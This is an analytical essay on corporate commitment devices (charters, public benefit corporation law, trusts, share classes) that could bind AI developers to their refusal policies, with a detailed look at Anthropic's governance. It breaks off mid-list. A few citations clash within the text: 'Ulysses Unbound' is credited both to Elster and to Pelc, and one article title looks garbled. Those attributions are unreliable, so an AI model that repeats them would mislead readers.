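# Corporate commitment devices that make it costly for AI developers to abandon refusal policies

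## What a commitment device is and what it would have to protect

Companies that build large AI models commonly publish refusal policies, which are rules about what their models will not do or what customers may not use them for. A developer may announce, for instance, that its model will not help anyone make a biological weapon, or that no customer may use it for mass surveillance. Developers write these policies themselves and, for the most part, can rewrite them. A commitment device is an arrangement set up now that makes it harder or more damaging to go back on a decision later. The leading AI companies are already subject to several, including charters that name a public purpose, trusts and foundations that choose directors, public pledges, customer contracts and reputation. Professional licensing applies to individuals instead. A doctor who breaks her profession's rules can lose her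 right to practice, whoever employs her.

A developer can adopt a refusal policy sincerely and later come to regret it. Suppose the policy costs little at first, because nobody is offering much money for the forbidden use, and it attracts cautious customers and researchers who would have gone elsewhere. Two years later, a large customer offers a contract that the policy rules out. By then the researchers have settled in and the earlier customers have built their software around the model, so most of those benefits will remain whatever the company does next. Its managers therefore weigh the new contract only against what they would still lose by abandoning the policy, and they may well choose the contract.

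### Four places where a refusal policy can sit

The same sentence of policy can sit in four different places, and different people can change it in each.

Usage terms are the general conditions that every customer accepts. The developer writes them and can change them on its own, usually with no more than notice to customers. It can also grant one customer an exception without changing the public text.

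A refusal policy can also be built into the model, through training that makes it decline certain requests, and into the written rules of behavior that guide the training. Examples of such rules are OpenAI's Model Spec and the constitution Anthropic wrote for its Claude models. Only the developer can change the training and the rules, as long as it keeps the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) to itself. Removing a trained refusal takes some engineering, but not much for a company that already trains models. Outsiders may not notice, since a developer could train a separate version for one customer and leave the published rules unchanged. If anyone can download the weights, people with some skill can train the refusals away, so the developer's commitment to keeping them makes little difference.

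A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which safeguards its models need at which levels of capability. It usually covers the most dangerous uses, such as help with weapons of mass destruction. Senior managers propose changes and the board typically approves them, so more people have to agree to change a framework than to change usage terms, but they are all company insiders. In 2026, Anthropic dropped its framework's pledge to pause development under certain conditions.

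The fourth place for a use restriction is a contract with a particular customer, such as the terms Anthropic and the Pentagon disputed in 2026. The restriction limits the customer, not the developer. Neither side can rewrite the contract alone, but if the developer later wants to permit the forbidden use, it can waive its right to object or propose an amendment, which the customer is unlikely to refuse.

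In all four places, the people who can drop the policy are the developer's own managers and directors, sometimes together with the customer who wants it gone. A commitment device has to involve someone else in that decision, or at least penalize those people for dropping the policy.

### Giving up one's own options

*An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956) uses a house sale to show why someone might want fewer options. A buyer values a house at $20,000 and would like to pay $16,000, but just announcing $16,000 as his limit convinces nobody. So he makes an enforceable bet with a third party under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would now cost him more than $21,000 in total, which is more than the house is worth to him, so $16,000 really is his limit. Once the seller knows of the bet, she can only take the offer or leave it. Schelling called the essence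 of such tactics a "voluntary but irreversible sacrifice of freedom of choice."

Much of the essay concerns how these sacrifices can be undone. The seller can offer the third party a small sum to cancel the bet, warning that otherwise she will sell at $16,000 and he will collect nothing. A penalty is therefore weaker than it looks if the person owed it can forgive it. Bets with many people would be harder to undo, because bringing them all into the negotiation costs money. Schelling also insisted that the opponent must not have the power to cancel the commitment. A use restriction fails that test when the customer who signed it is also pressing for its removal.

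A party that cannot make an enforceable bet can stake its reputation instead, but only if both its original position and the final outcome are public. Otherwise, nobody can tell that it retreated. Schelling, borrowing an image from the journalist Walter Lippmann, compared this kind of protection to the plate glass window of a jewelry store, which anyone can break easily but not without causing an uproar.

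Vague wording undermines even a public commitment. In 1950 the Economic Cooperation Administration, which ran American aid under the Marshall Plan, declared that it would give larger allotments to countries with sound policies and smaller ones to the rest. Because it had not fixed the base amounts, nobody could have checked whether it had raised or lowered a country's allotment, so the plan was hard to believe. A rule against "harmful surveillance" has the same defect if no one has settled what counts as harmful. Schelling expected a party backing away from a commitment to look for such vagueness and present its concession as a reinterpretation of its original promise. The party can also retreat in steps too small to provoke a response.

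### Why a sincere plan comes apart

Schelling's buyer binds himself to beat an opponent, but the developer in the opening example faces only a later version of itself with different incentives. The standard analysis of that case comes from macroeconomics. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) showed that a planner who always does what is best from the present moment onward can end up worse off than one who follows a fixed rule.

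One of their examples is a flood plain. The best outcome is that nobody builds there. Once houses are built, however, the government's best choice is to protect them with dams and levees. People foresee this, so they build, and the government pays for the dams. A stated policy of never building dams would have kept the plain empty, but only if people had believed it. Patents pose the same problem. Once an invention exists, it is efficient to let everyone copy it, but people would invent less if they expected the government to allow this.

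The two-period version makes the mechanism exact. Let π₁ and π₂ be the planner's policies in the first and second periods, and x₁ and x₂ what everyone else does. People look ahead, so x₁ depends on the policy they expect later: x₁ = X₁(π₁, π₂) and x₂ = X₂(x₁, π₁, π₂). The planner wants to maximize S(x₁, x₂, π₁, π₂). When the second period arrives, x₁ has already happened, and the planner picks the π₂ for which

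∂S/∂x₂ · ∂X₂/∂π₂ + ∂S/∂π₂ = 0.

The plan that would have been best from the start satisfies a longer condition:

∂S/∂x₂ · ∂X₂/∂π₂ + ∂S/∂π₂ + ∂X₁/∂π₂ · [∂S/∂x₁ + ∂S/∂x₂ · ∂X₂/∂x₁] = 0.

The added term measures how the expected later policy affects early behavior, and the value of that behavior. In the second period, the planner has no reason to count it. For an AI developer, x₁ would be the decisions of researchers to join and customers to sign up because they expected the refusal policy to last. Unless the added term is zero, the developer will later want to depart from its best plan. Economists call this time inconsistency. It can arise without weakness of will or a change of values.

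Kydland and Prescott proposed rules simple enough that everyone can see a deviation, and institutions that make the rules slow to change except in emergencies. For example, they suggested that Congress legislate fiscal and monetary rules that take effect only after two years. A two-year delay would constrain a company too, since few customers will wait that long for a use they want this quarter.

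Organizations have the same problem with their own staff. *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism* (Williamson, 1985) retells a case that the economist Branko Horvat recorded in a socialist enterprise. A computer center was losing money, so the enterprise's council promised the center's members a share of any improvement on the previous year. A capable new manager then produced enormous gains. The council declared the scheme inapplicable and distributed the surplus as it saw fit, explaining that it had not known the members could do so well. The center went back to making losses. The council could back out without defying a court because it had the power to revoke its own promise.

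### Hostages

Williamson wrote about business deals in which one side must invest before the other has to perform. His remedy was a "hostage," something of value that a party forfeits if it backs out, and his model shows why a company might offer one willingly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a supplier must spend $10 on special equipment before a customer decides whether to take delivery of one unit, which would cost another $30 to make. The unit could turn out to be worth anything from $0 to $100 to the customer, with every value equally likely. If the customer can cancel for free, the supplier needs a price of $50 to break even, and the customer cancels half the time. If the customer forfeits $10 to the supplier on canceling, the break-even price falls to $40 and the customer takes delivery 70 percent of the time. The customer gives up free cancellation in return for the lower price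 and, counting the forfeits, ends up $2 better off on average.

A developer that binds itself to a refusal policy hopes for a similar bargain, with trust in place of a discount. But whoever holds the hostage, the thing of value the developer stands to lose, may provoke a breach in order to keep it. In Williamson's example, a king who loves two daughters equally and must hand one over to prove his good faith does better to send the ugly one, because her keeper has less reason to hold on to her. Similarly, a clause that paid an outsider a large sum whenever a developer broke its refusal policy would give that outsider a motive to manufacture a breach, though if the clause paid nobody, there might be no one who cared to enforce it.

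### Ulysses and the rowers

The best-known example of self-binding comes from the *Odyssey*. Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths, so he has his crew tie him to the mast and plug their own ears. The philosopher Jon Elster built a theory on the episode. As Verbeek (2007) restates the definition, an agent commits herself when she acts now so that her later options are a proper subset of those she would otherwise have had. Corporate devices seldom bind as firmly as Ulysses's ropes, because a company can nearly always find some way to reverse itself and has to consider only what it would lose by doing so.

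Elster (2000), in *Ulysses Unbound*, later became more skeptical of applying the Ulysses analogy to constitutions. He was influenced by his mentor, the historian Jens Arup Seip, who had remarked that political actors only try to bind others, never themselves. Elster thought this too stark but closer to the truth than his own earlier view, and pointed out that Ulysses also put wax in the rowers' ears. Similarly, founders who write a mission into a company's charter are mostly binding later directors and investors. The wax made the rowers good enforcers because they could hear neither the song nor Ulysses' orders to untie him. An enforcer whom the company pays, appoints or can persuade lacks that protection from influence.

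### Devices and signals

A commitment device gives later managers a reason to keep a policy they would rather reverse, as a bond does if the company would forfeit it on reversal. A developer that turns down a lucrative contract today, or gives a large sum to safety research, shows that its present managers care. That is a sign of good intentions but not a commitment device, because the money is gone whether or not a later manager keeps the policy. Williamson makes a related distinction between the screening effect of a hostage, which helps to sort good partners from bad ones before a deal, and its bonding effect, which operates afterwards.

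Some acts, such as a loud public promise, both reveal a company's intent and put its reputation at stake. How much the promise restrains the company later depends on whether people remember it, notice a reversal and act on it. Even if they don't, the signal has some value, because a company whose leaders have made real sacrifices may be more likely to make them again. That prediction depends on those particular leaders, though, and they can leave.

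### An illustrative model

A simple illustrative model shows why the penalty for breaking a policy can matter less than it seems. Let G be what the developer gains by dropping the policy. The developer has two exit routes from the commitment. It can break the policy while leaving it formally in place, or it can amend the policy openly.

Cost of breaking = p × L + R₁

Cost of amending = A + R₂

Here p is the chance that someone enforces the policy, L is the penalty if they do, and R₁ is the reputation the developer loses by breaking its word. A is the cost of the amendment procedure, and R₂ is the reputation lost by amending. The policy survives only if G is smaller than both the cost of breaking it and the cost of amending it.

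In this invented example, p = 0.5 and the other values, in millions of dollars, are L = 1, R₁ = 50, A = 2, R₂ = 20 and G = 30. Breaking the policy costs 0.5 + 50 = 50.5 against a gain of 30, so the developer would lose 20.5. Amending it costs 2 + 20 = 22, which leaves a profit of 8, so the developer amends the policy away.

Raising the penalty L a hundredfold would increase the cost of a breach to 100 but would not protect the policy, because the developer would amend the policy rather than breach it. Protecting the policy requires making amendment more costly. With R₂ at 20, A must rise from 2 to more than 10. Requiring a vote of outside trustees might achieve this, as might a long delay, which works partly by reducing G.

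Another assumption in the model is that outsiders will discover a breach. If they had only a one-in-five chance of discovering it, the expected loss of reputation would drop from 50 to 10, and a quiet breach would become the exit with the smallest loss. Other exits, such as waiving the policy for one customer or removing the enforcer, must also be compared, because the strength of the commitment depends on whichever exit carries the smallest loss. Nobody can measure R₁ or R₂ with much confidence, and G can grow quickly in a fast-growing industry while a penalty set in dollars stays the same.

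### What binding costs

The strongest device is not necessarily the best one, because a rule fixed early may prove wrong. A ban on all help with dangerous pathogens could deny help to vaccine researchers, and a rule written for a chatbot may fit badly once the same model runs software on its own. Making a rule hard to amend blocks good changes as well as bad ones. Elster (2003), in *Don't burn your bridge before you come to it*, discusses the traditional claim that precommitment is a calm decision made to prevent impassioned ones, but in a company the later decision may be the better informed one. In *Ulysses Unbound*, the political scientist Pelc (2026) asks his students how the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust. An outside trustee would face a similar problem if a board wanted to drop a refusal policy.

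Long commercial contracts suggest a partial answer. Williamson quotes a thirty-two-year coal contract in which the Nevada Power Company and its trading partner admit that they cannot foresee everything. Either side can claim that events have made the terms inequitable, and a base price more than 10 percent away from the market price counts as a hardship. The two then have sixty days to agree on an adjustment, and if they can't, the matter goes to arbitration. So the terms can change, but neither party can decide alone that they must. A refusal policy could have a similar exception for emergencies, but if the developer itself declares the emergency, it can use the exception to abandon the policy.

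### Five questions to ask of any device

These arguments yield five questions to put to each of the devices around AI developers.

1. What exactly does it bind? A charter may commit directors to a broad public purpose without mentioning any particular refusal, and a rule in the usage terms may not reach a model trained for one customer.

2. Who can enforce it? Someone needs to be able to detect a breach, to have standing (the legal right to bring a complaint before a court) or some other power to act, and to want to use it when the moment comes.

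3. Who can undo it? This covers amendment, waiver and reinterpretation as well as the removal of the enforcer, and it matters most whether those people also stand to gain from the change.

4. How large is the cost of the cheapest exit route, compared with what the developer could plausibly gain by taking it?

5. Who bears that cost? A fine that falls on shareholders three years later may weigh little with an executive whose bonus depends on this year's sales, while the loss of a personal license would fall on the executive directly.

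## Public benefit corporation charters

A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose charter names a public purpose that directors must weigh alongside stockholders' returns. Delaware, the legal home of most large American companies, created the form in 2013. Anthropic is a PBC, and OpenAI turned its for-profit arm into one in 2025. The law firm Weil counts nearly two dozen Delaware PBCs whose shares trade publicly or soon will.

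Managers can't rewrite a charter on their own, so it seems a good place to put a refusal policy, though the charter may not require much of them.

### What directors have to do

Delaware's rules for public benefit corporations (PBCs) are in sections 361 to 368 of its corporation law, the *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter. Several sections are technical. Section 361 applies ordinary corporate law to PBCs except where the special rules differ, sections 363 and 364 deal with nonprofit mergers and stock certificates, and section 368 leaves other companies unaffected. Section 362 requires the charter to identify at least one specific public benefit. Almost any positive effect on people other than stockholders qualifies, including artistic, environmental, medical or technological effects.

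The main duty is in Section 365, which requires directors to run the company in a way that balances the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit in the charter. The section does not weight or rank the three.

The statute also protects directors generously. A director satisfies the duty if the decision is informed and disinterested, and is not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve." The Delaware lawyers Greco and Guarnera (2026), in *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties*, liken this to the business judgment rule, under which courts decline to second-guess honest and informed business decisions. Owning stock does not by itself make a director "interested," so a director whose shares would rise on news of a surveillance contract can vote for the contract and keep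 the protection. Unless the charter provides otherwise, a director without a conflict does not act disloyally or in bad faith by failing to balance the three interests. This matters because Delaware companies commonly exempt their directors from paying damages for less serious breaches.

Section 365 protects a PBC board whether it upholds its refusal policy or abandons it. For example, a government agency might offer two PBCs with the same charter and refusal policy $2 billion a year each for a use the policy forbids. Both boards read the same memos on the money, the people under surveillance and the company's mission, but one refuses the contract and the other signs it. The first board can tell angry investors that the law allowed it to put the mission ahead of the money, and the second can tell its critics that the law allowed its decision too.

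The public benefit corporation (PBC) form gives only a limited advantage to a board that wants to turn down a lucrative contract. Directors of an ordinary company can also refuse one if they can plausibly connect the refusal to the company's long-run value, for instance by pointing to customers who would leave. PBC directors don't have to make that argument. The form matters most when a board is selling the company, since an ordinary board then has to concentrate on price.

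### Who can complain

The people a refusal policy protects have no claim under these rules. Under Section 365, directors owe no duty to someone merely because that person has an interest in the public benefit or is affected by the company's conduct. A person who was spied on with a model's help might have a case under privacy law, but couldn't sue the directors for neglecting the charter's purpose.

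Only stockholders can sue to enforce the balancing duty, and section 367 requires those suing to own together at least 2 percent of the company's shares or, if the company is listed on a national exchange, the lesser of 2 percent and $2 million worth of stock. For a company worth $500 billion, the minimum would be $10 billion if it were private and $2 million if it were listed. A public offering therefore makes it far easier for a mission-minded investor to sue, though it also exposes the developer to more pressure for profit. An advocacy group with a wealthy donor could meet the lower threshold, but to sue on the company's behalf it would generally need to have held shares when the board made the decision being challenged.

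Stockholders are still an odd choice to enforce a refusal policy, because they share in the profits from dropping it. If dropping it made money, the company has also suffered no obvious loss for a court to compensate, so stockholders who sued would instead need an order stopping the contract that breaks the policy.

Stockholders would also need to know that the company had dropped its refusal policy. Section 366 requires a PBC to report to its stockholders at least every two years on how it has promoted its public benefit. The board sets the objectives and standards, then assesses the company's success. Unless the charter or bylaws require it, the company need not publish the report or use an outside certifier. A board that never listed the refusal policy among its objectives could leave the policy's removal out of the report. Detection is a weak point more generally. In *Berkeley Law professor*,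 an article on Anthropic's public offering, the law professor Gadinis (2026) considers monitoring the company's greatest challenge and notes that Anthropic has warned investors that its monitoring does not cover every deployment of its models.

### The vote to leave

A Delaware public benefit corporation (PBC) once needed the approval of two-thirds of its outstanding voting stock to delete or amend its stated benefit, or to merge into a company whose charter lacked the same one. The Delaware General Assembly's *Chapter 256* removed that requirement in 2020. The default is now the rule for ordinary charter amendments, under which the board proposes a change and a majority of the outstanding voting stock approves it. Lawmakers had been making it easier to become a PBC since 2015, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. Morrison Foerster, another firm, noted in 2020 that the lower threshold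 applied both to companies becoming PBCs and to companies ceasing to be PBCs.

The difference is large for a company with a dominant voting bloc. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed for its public offering, reports that a company organized by its co-founders holds 50.1 percent of the votes on general stockholder matters. Under the old rule, a bloc of that size would have needed about a third of the remaining votes to change the company's purpose, but under the current default it needs none. The board must still propose the amendment, and a charter can require a larger vote than the statute does. Without such a requirement, controlling stockholders can quickly approve abandoning the commitment on their own.

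The best-known AI company to give up benefit corporation status is Elon Musk's xAI, which registered in 2023 under Nevada's version of the public benefit corporation. In August 2025 CNBC reported, from state records, that xAI had given up the status by May 2024. If that is right, the company faced no visible consequences for more than a year because hardly anyone outside it knew. Nevada's statute differs from Delaware's, so the case does not test the Delaware vote. It does suggest that amending a charter can cause almost no reputational damage when a founder is in control and the company has no duty to announce the change prominently.

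SpaceX, another of Musk's companies, has since absorbed xAI. Gadinis contrasts Anthropic's prospectus with the one SpaceX filed in June 2026, which described the "Spicy" and "Unhinged" modes of xAI's Grok chatbot as giving users more flexibility and control. Gadinis attributes the difference to business models. xAI relies on advertising, which rewards an engaging and less constrained chatbot, while Anthropic sells predictability to banks, insurers and drugmakers. xAI's loss of public benefit status probably doesn't explain the difference.

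### The first court decision

For thirteen years no Delaware court ruled directly on the duties of PBC directors. The first decision, *Drakes Landing Associates v. Tilden Park Capital Management*, came on July 29, 2026, and did not involve AI. Sidley's *Court of Chancery Confirms No Price-Maximization Duty on Public Benefit Corporation Directors* (2026) describes the facts. MPower Financing, a PBC that lends to international students, was short of cash in early 2025 and about to breach its debt agreements. Two investment firms that already held nearly $109 million of its debt and about a quarter of its stock offered to lend roughly $28 million more. The deal let them appoint a majority of the board and convert their debt into shares, which would raise their stake to nearly 85 percent. A committee of three independent directors hired its own advisers, looked for other offers and approved the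 deal without a stockholder vote.

Other stockholders sued, relying on the *Revlon* doctrine, named after a 1986 case, which requires directors selling control of a company to seek the best price reasonably available. Vice Chancellor Nathan Cook held that a PBC's directors have no duty to pursue price alone, because such a duty would contradict the statute, which requires them to balance three interests. He left open whether courts should examine these sales more closely than other board decisions, and dismissed the case because the plaintiffs had not overcome the protection in section 365.

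The plaintiffs had conceded that the committee was disinterested. They argued that it was uninformed only because it had not searched hard enough for better terms, which concerned the stockholders' money and neither of the other interests. The court read the sound-judgment test as a bar on corporate waste, meaning a deal in which the company receives essentially nothing, and MPower had received cash it badly needed.

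The only Delaware ruling on PBC directors' duties came in a suit by investors who wanted more money, so the court never had to decide whether the deal was good for students. Morrison Foerster (2026) observes that the complaint used the words "public benefit" only once, to describe MPower's corporate form. A better-prepared complaint about the abandonment of a mission might fare differently, but it would face considerable obstacles. A lucrative contract would be very hard to challenge as waste. Morrison Foerster also reads the court's reasoning to suggest that directors could defend themselves by showing that they had considered any one of the three interests. On that reading, a board that dropped a refusal policy after carefully studying the revenue would be safe even if it had never discussed the people affected. However, the court was addressing a complaint that ignored two of the interests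 entirely, and a later court may well decline to take its reasoning that far. The firm advises boards to consider all three interests and to keep a record of doing so.

In *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*, Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco conclude that a disinterested and informed board acting with a rational purpose should have "significant protection and flexibility." They are partners at Wilson Sonsini, which advises Anthropic. Flexibility is useful to a board that wants to keep its promises, but a commitment device is supposed to limit the board's flexibility.

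### A broad purpose and a named prohibition

Anthropic's charter commits it to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity." This language doesn't mention weapons, surveillance or refusal, so a board could cite it either to reject a military contract or to accept one on the ground that democracies need the best AI. In *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Morley, Berger and Simmerman, three of the company's outside lawyers, explain the founders' view that Anthropic can lead on safety only if it also leads in technology and sales. Directors who sincerely believe that can defend almost any large contract as a contribution to safety.

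Experts quoted in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026), an Associated Press report on the 2026 filing, found similar latitude in how the company may measure its benefit to society. One of them, Sarah Kreps of Cornell University, doubted that people immersed in Silicon Valley would ask the right questions about what counts as a public benefit. She expects the test to come when providing the benefit becomes costly, and wonders whether competition from more permissive Chinese models will lead American companies to rethink their guardrails. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) thinks the filing already plays down the company's willingness to bear significant costs for safety. A prospectus is written to sell shares, so its tone is weak evidence of what the directors would do, but it does set new investors' expectations of them.

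A charter could be more specific and provide, for example, that the company shall not supply its models for the mass surveillance of a country's residents. If the founders listed this as one of the company's public benefits, directors could weigh it against revenue, and section 365 would protect their decision. To bind directors, the clause would have to limit what the company has the power to do. Section 124 of Delaware's corporation law lets a stockholder ask a court to stop an act that exceeds the company's powers, and the state's attorney general can also sue. The minimum shareholding required to challenge how directors balance interests should not apply to these suits. Even then, the court may set a contract aside only if it considers that fair.

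Drafters of a charter ban on mass surveillance work would have to define mass surveillance, or a later board could reinterpret the phrase. The ban would have to cover subsidiaries, licensees and any buyer of the model's weights, since otherwise the company could pass the work to an affiliate. An independent party would need access to the customer contracts. The clause would also need protection against amendment, such as a requirement that any change be approved by 80 percent of the stock or by an outside holder of a special share. Delaware lets a charter require such a stockholder vote, and removing the requirement then takes the same 80 percent. The wording should also cover changes made through a merger, which courts have sometimes treated as a separate way around a protected charter term.

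All this would make the clause hard to amend, even if it turned out to forbid something useful, such as tracing an epidemic. For this reason, founders understandably prefer a purpose that nobody could object to.

### What Twitter's board might have done

The public benefit corporation (PBC) form may be most useful when a board decides whether to sell the company, since a new owner could discard every refusal policy at once. In the Associated Press report, Gadinis illustrates this with Musk's purchase of Twitter in 2022. Even if the directors had thought Musk was "the wrong guy to police the public square," in Gadinis's account, refusing his offer would have breached their duties to stockholders because it was far above what their advisers believed the company was worth. An ordinary Delaware board has some room to resist a bid that it honestly considers too low, but these directors could hardly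 have claimed that. Had Twitter been a PBC, they would have had legal grounds to weigh their objection to the buyer against the price.

The directors of an ordinary AI company might feel obliged to sell to the highest bidder, whatever that bidder planned to do with the models, but a PBC's directors need not. *Drakes Landing* supports this argument, although its remarks about *Revlon* don't bind later courts. Some lawyers call this feature of PBCs a "sweet pill," after the poison pills that companies use to fend off hostile bidders. For an AI developer, it removes, or at least limits, one way out of a refusal policy.

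Directors of a public benefit corporation would also be free to sell the company. If Twitter had been one, its board could have considered Twitter's role as a public square and still accepted the $44 billion offer, with the same protection from lawsuits as if it had refused.

### Who elects and pays the directors

Corporate law scholars have long disagreed about whether directors would use such freedom. Lucian Bebchuk and Roberto Tallarita, in *The Illusory Promise of Stakeholder Governance* (2020), argue that they mostly would not. Stockholders elect the directors and can replace them. Executives and directors receive much of their pay in stock, and their next job may depend on how investors regard them. Permission to consider other people's interests doesn't change these incentives, so company leaders will tend to help others only where that also helps stockholders. Bebchuk and Tallarita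 add that a show of concern can do harm if it persuades lawmakers that regulation is unnecessary.

Many American states have laws that allow directors to consider employees, customers and communities when selling a company. *For Whom Corporate Leaders Bargain*, by Lucian Bebchuk, Kobi Kastiel and Roberto Tallarita, examines more than a hundred sales to private equity firms under such laws. Corporate leaders bargained for higher prices for stockholders and often for benefits for themselves, but obtained very little for anyone else. A public benefit corporation's directors are required to consider other interests, not just allowed to. But the difference is smaller than it sounds, because few people can enforce the requirement and directors who claim to have complied are well protected.

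The argument is weaker where a refusal policy is good for business. If Gadinis is right that Anthropic's customers pay for trust, then stockholders have their own reason to keep the policy, at least until someone offers more than that customer trust is worth. The argument also assumes that ordinary investors choose the board. At Anthropic, the founders hold a majority of the general votes, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, elects most of the directors. By Bebchuk and Tallarita's logic, directors would then follow the founders and the trustees instead. Morley and colleagues describe the PBC charter as only the company's "first step" and the trust as its main innovation, probably because the charter changes what directors may do but leaves open who appoints them.

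## How Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust works and how it can be overridden

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) has up to five trustees, who choose most of the company's directors and own none of its stock. It is a mission guardian, a body that investors do not choose and that can put a company's mission ahead of their wishes. Announcing the trust in 2023, Anthropic described it as a different kind of stockholder that would give directors a reason to use the freedom the charter allowed them.

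The trustees elect directors, the directors appoint the chief executive, and the chief executive's staff decide what Anthropic's model Claude will refuse to do. Because the trustees don't vote on refusal policies themselves, the trust's effect on refusals depends on how much influence it keeps at each step and on who can take its power away.

### From the trustees to a refusal

Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees, and the sitting trustees fill later vacancies by majority vote. Trustees serve one-year terms, with no limit on renewals. They have no financial stake in the company, so they don't profit if a surveillance contract raises the share price.

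Anthropic has a say in choosing new trustees. The trustees select them "in consultation with Anthropic," as the company put it when the national security expert Richard Fontaine joined. They must also give advance notice to the board's nominating and governance committee, according to Zinner (2026) in *Anthropic After the IPO*, which describes the final prospectus of November 2026. One member of that committee is Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and the sister of its chief executive, Dario Amodei. She can sit on it partly because the trust picks most of the board, so Nasdaq counts Anthropic as a "controlled company" and exempts it from having an independent nominating committee, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report.

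The trust's main power comes from a single share of Class T stock, which lets it elect and remove four of the seven directors. The share carries no claim on profits and no vote on general stockholder business. According to Zinner, one of the four seats requires additional approval. If that approval must come from outside the trust, the trust can fill only three of the seven seats on its own.

Anthropic must also notify the trust before taking certain actions. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), gives two examples from the September 2026 charter: transferring a sufficiently capable model and transferring a majority of the company's shares. Notice gives the trustees time to object through the directors they elected, but not a veto. Neither example would cover giving a customer an exception to a use restriction while the model stays on Anthropic's own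 computers.

Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, describes the trust as able to block important decisions. This is probably shorthand for what its directors can do. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that, according to Anthropic's registration statement, the trustees have no authority over daily management or setting strategy.

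Anthropic's directors can dismiss the chief executive, and the two members of the board's safety and risk committee in October 2026, Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, both hold seats that the trust fills. But the law protects directors of a public benefit corporation whether they keep a refusal policy or drop it. If they dropped one, the trust's remedy would be to replace them.

Suppose Anthropic's managers decide to let one government agency use Claude for mass surveillance. The trustees might learn of it from a director or the press, or they might never learn of it. If they did, they could advise the board and the company's leaders against it. If that failed, they could press for intervention from the directors they elected and replace any who refused. The new directors could then restore the refusal policy or fire the chief executive.

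The threat alone might be enough. But replacing directors over one contract is a drastic step, and the trustees may well save it for something closer to a catastrophe. Anthropic said in 2023 that it expected the trust to focus mainly on extreme events and long-range issues, not ordinary commercial strategy. Its examples were making sure that leaders test future models for catastrophic risks, or protect them against theft by foreign states, before rushing to release them. A rule against helping with biological weapons clearly falls within that focus, but it is less obvious that a rule against surveillance does.

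### The phase-in and the empty seats

The trust began as a "Long-Term Benefit Committee" in the documents for Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. The committee was not due to elect a director until 2023, and the company redesigned it in the meantime. Morley and colleagues write that under the new plan, the trust would at first elect one of five directors, then two, then three, as time passed or Anthropic raised more money. Anthropic promised that the trust would elect a majority within four years. It said it delayed this because it wanted room to correct an untested structure and thought young companies work best with few people to satisfy.

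The board later grew to seven members, and in February 2026 the trust gained the right to elect four of them. By April it had filled all four seats with the software executive Jay Kreps, the Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, the former White House official Liddell, and Narasimhan, who runs the drugmaker Novartis. Kreps resigned in May.

His seat was still empty in early October, when loops listed the board. The trust had elected three of the six remaining directors. The others were the two Amodeis and Yasmin Razavi, the preferred stockholders' choice. Under the September charter, the chief executive could break a tie if he was a director and had no conflict of interest. So for more than four months the trust's directors could not outvote the others, and Dario Amodei would usually have decided a tied vote. The trustees could have ended this at any time by filling the seat.

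Only one of the trust's five original trustees remains, its chair Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. The other four were Jason Matheny of the RAND Corporation, Kanika Bahl of the charity Evidence Action, Zach Robinson of Effective Ventures and Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center and was the group's specialist in AI safety research. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists the four trustees in office in October 2026 as Shah, Fontaine, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs. The fifth seat was still vacant when Anthropic filed its final prospectus.

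Mowshowitz complains that the Trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The current trustees do seem well suited to judging some refusal policies. Fontaine heads a national security think tank, and Stubbs belongs to JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government on security, so both should be able to judge a rule about weapons. They would find it harder to judge a dispute over whether a model's safeguards work without outside help.

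### Five classes of stock

Anthropic reorganized its stock for its public offering in November 2026. Its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed two days before trading began, describes five classes of stock.

| Class | Who holds it | Voting rights | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | One vote per share, together 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
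| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |
| F | A company that the seven co-founders own | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes four of the seven directors | No |

In the general vote, stockholders elect the three directors whom the trust does not choose and decide most other stockholder questions. The single Class F share outvotes all the Class A shares together, so the founders can fill all three seats. In 2023, Anthropic created a seat to guarantee investors a director of their own, but under the final terms, outside investors cannot elect anyone without the founders' agreement. The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported that the company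 was asking existing stockholders to approve the change.

The founders' control does not depend on how much of Anthropic they own. Each has pledged to give away 80 percent of their stock, and Lichtenberg calculates that they could give away 98 percent and still keep the controlling vote. If most of the founders cannot agree, the Class F share's votes are divided in the same proportions as the Class A votes. The share disappears after 90 days with fewer than three of the seven founders still at the company. The board would then divide into three groups serving staggered three-year terms, which companies have long used to slow hostile takeovers. Class T has no expiry date, and Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left.

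### What it takes to overrule the trust

Anthropic has always acknowledged that the trust has an override threshold, the share of votes needed to remove a mission guardian or its powers without its consent. Its 2023 announcement described "failsafe" provisions under which a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the trust without the trustees' agreement. The required supermajority would rise as the trust gained power, but the announcement gave no percentages.

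Later accounts appear to conflict:

- Some put the threshold at 85 percent of voting power.
- In June 2026 Fortune (2026), describing an academic paper, reported that a supermajority of investors could terminate the arrangement.
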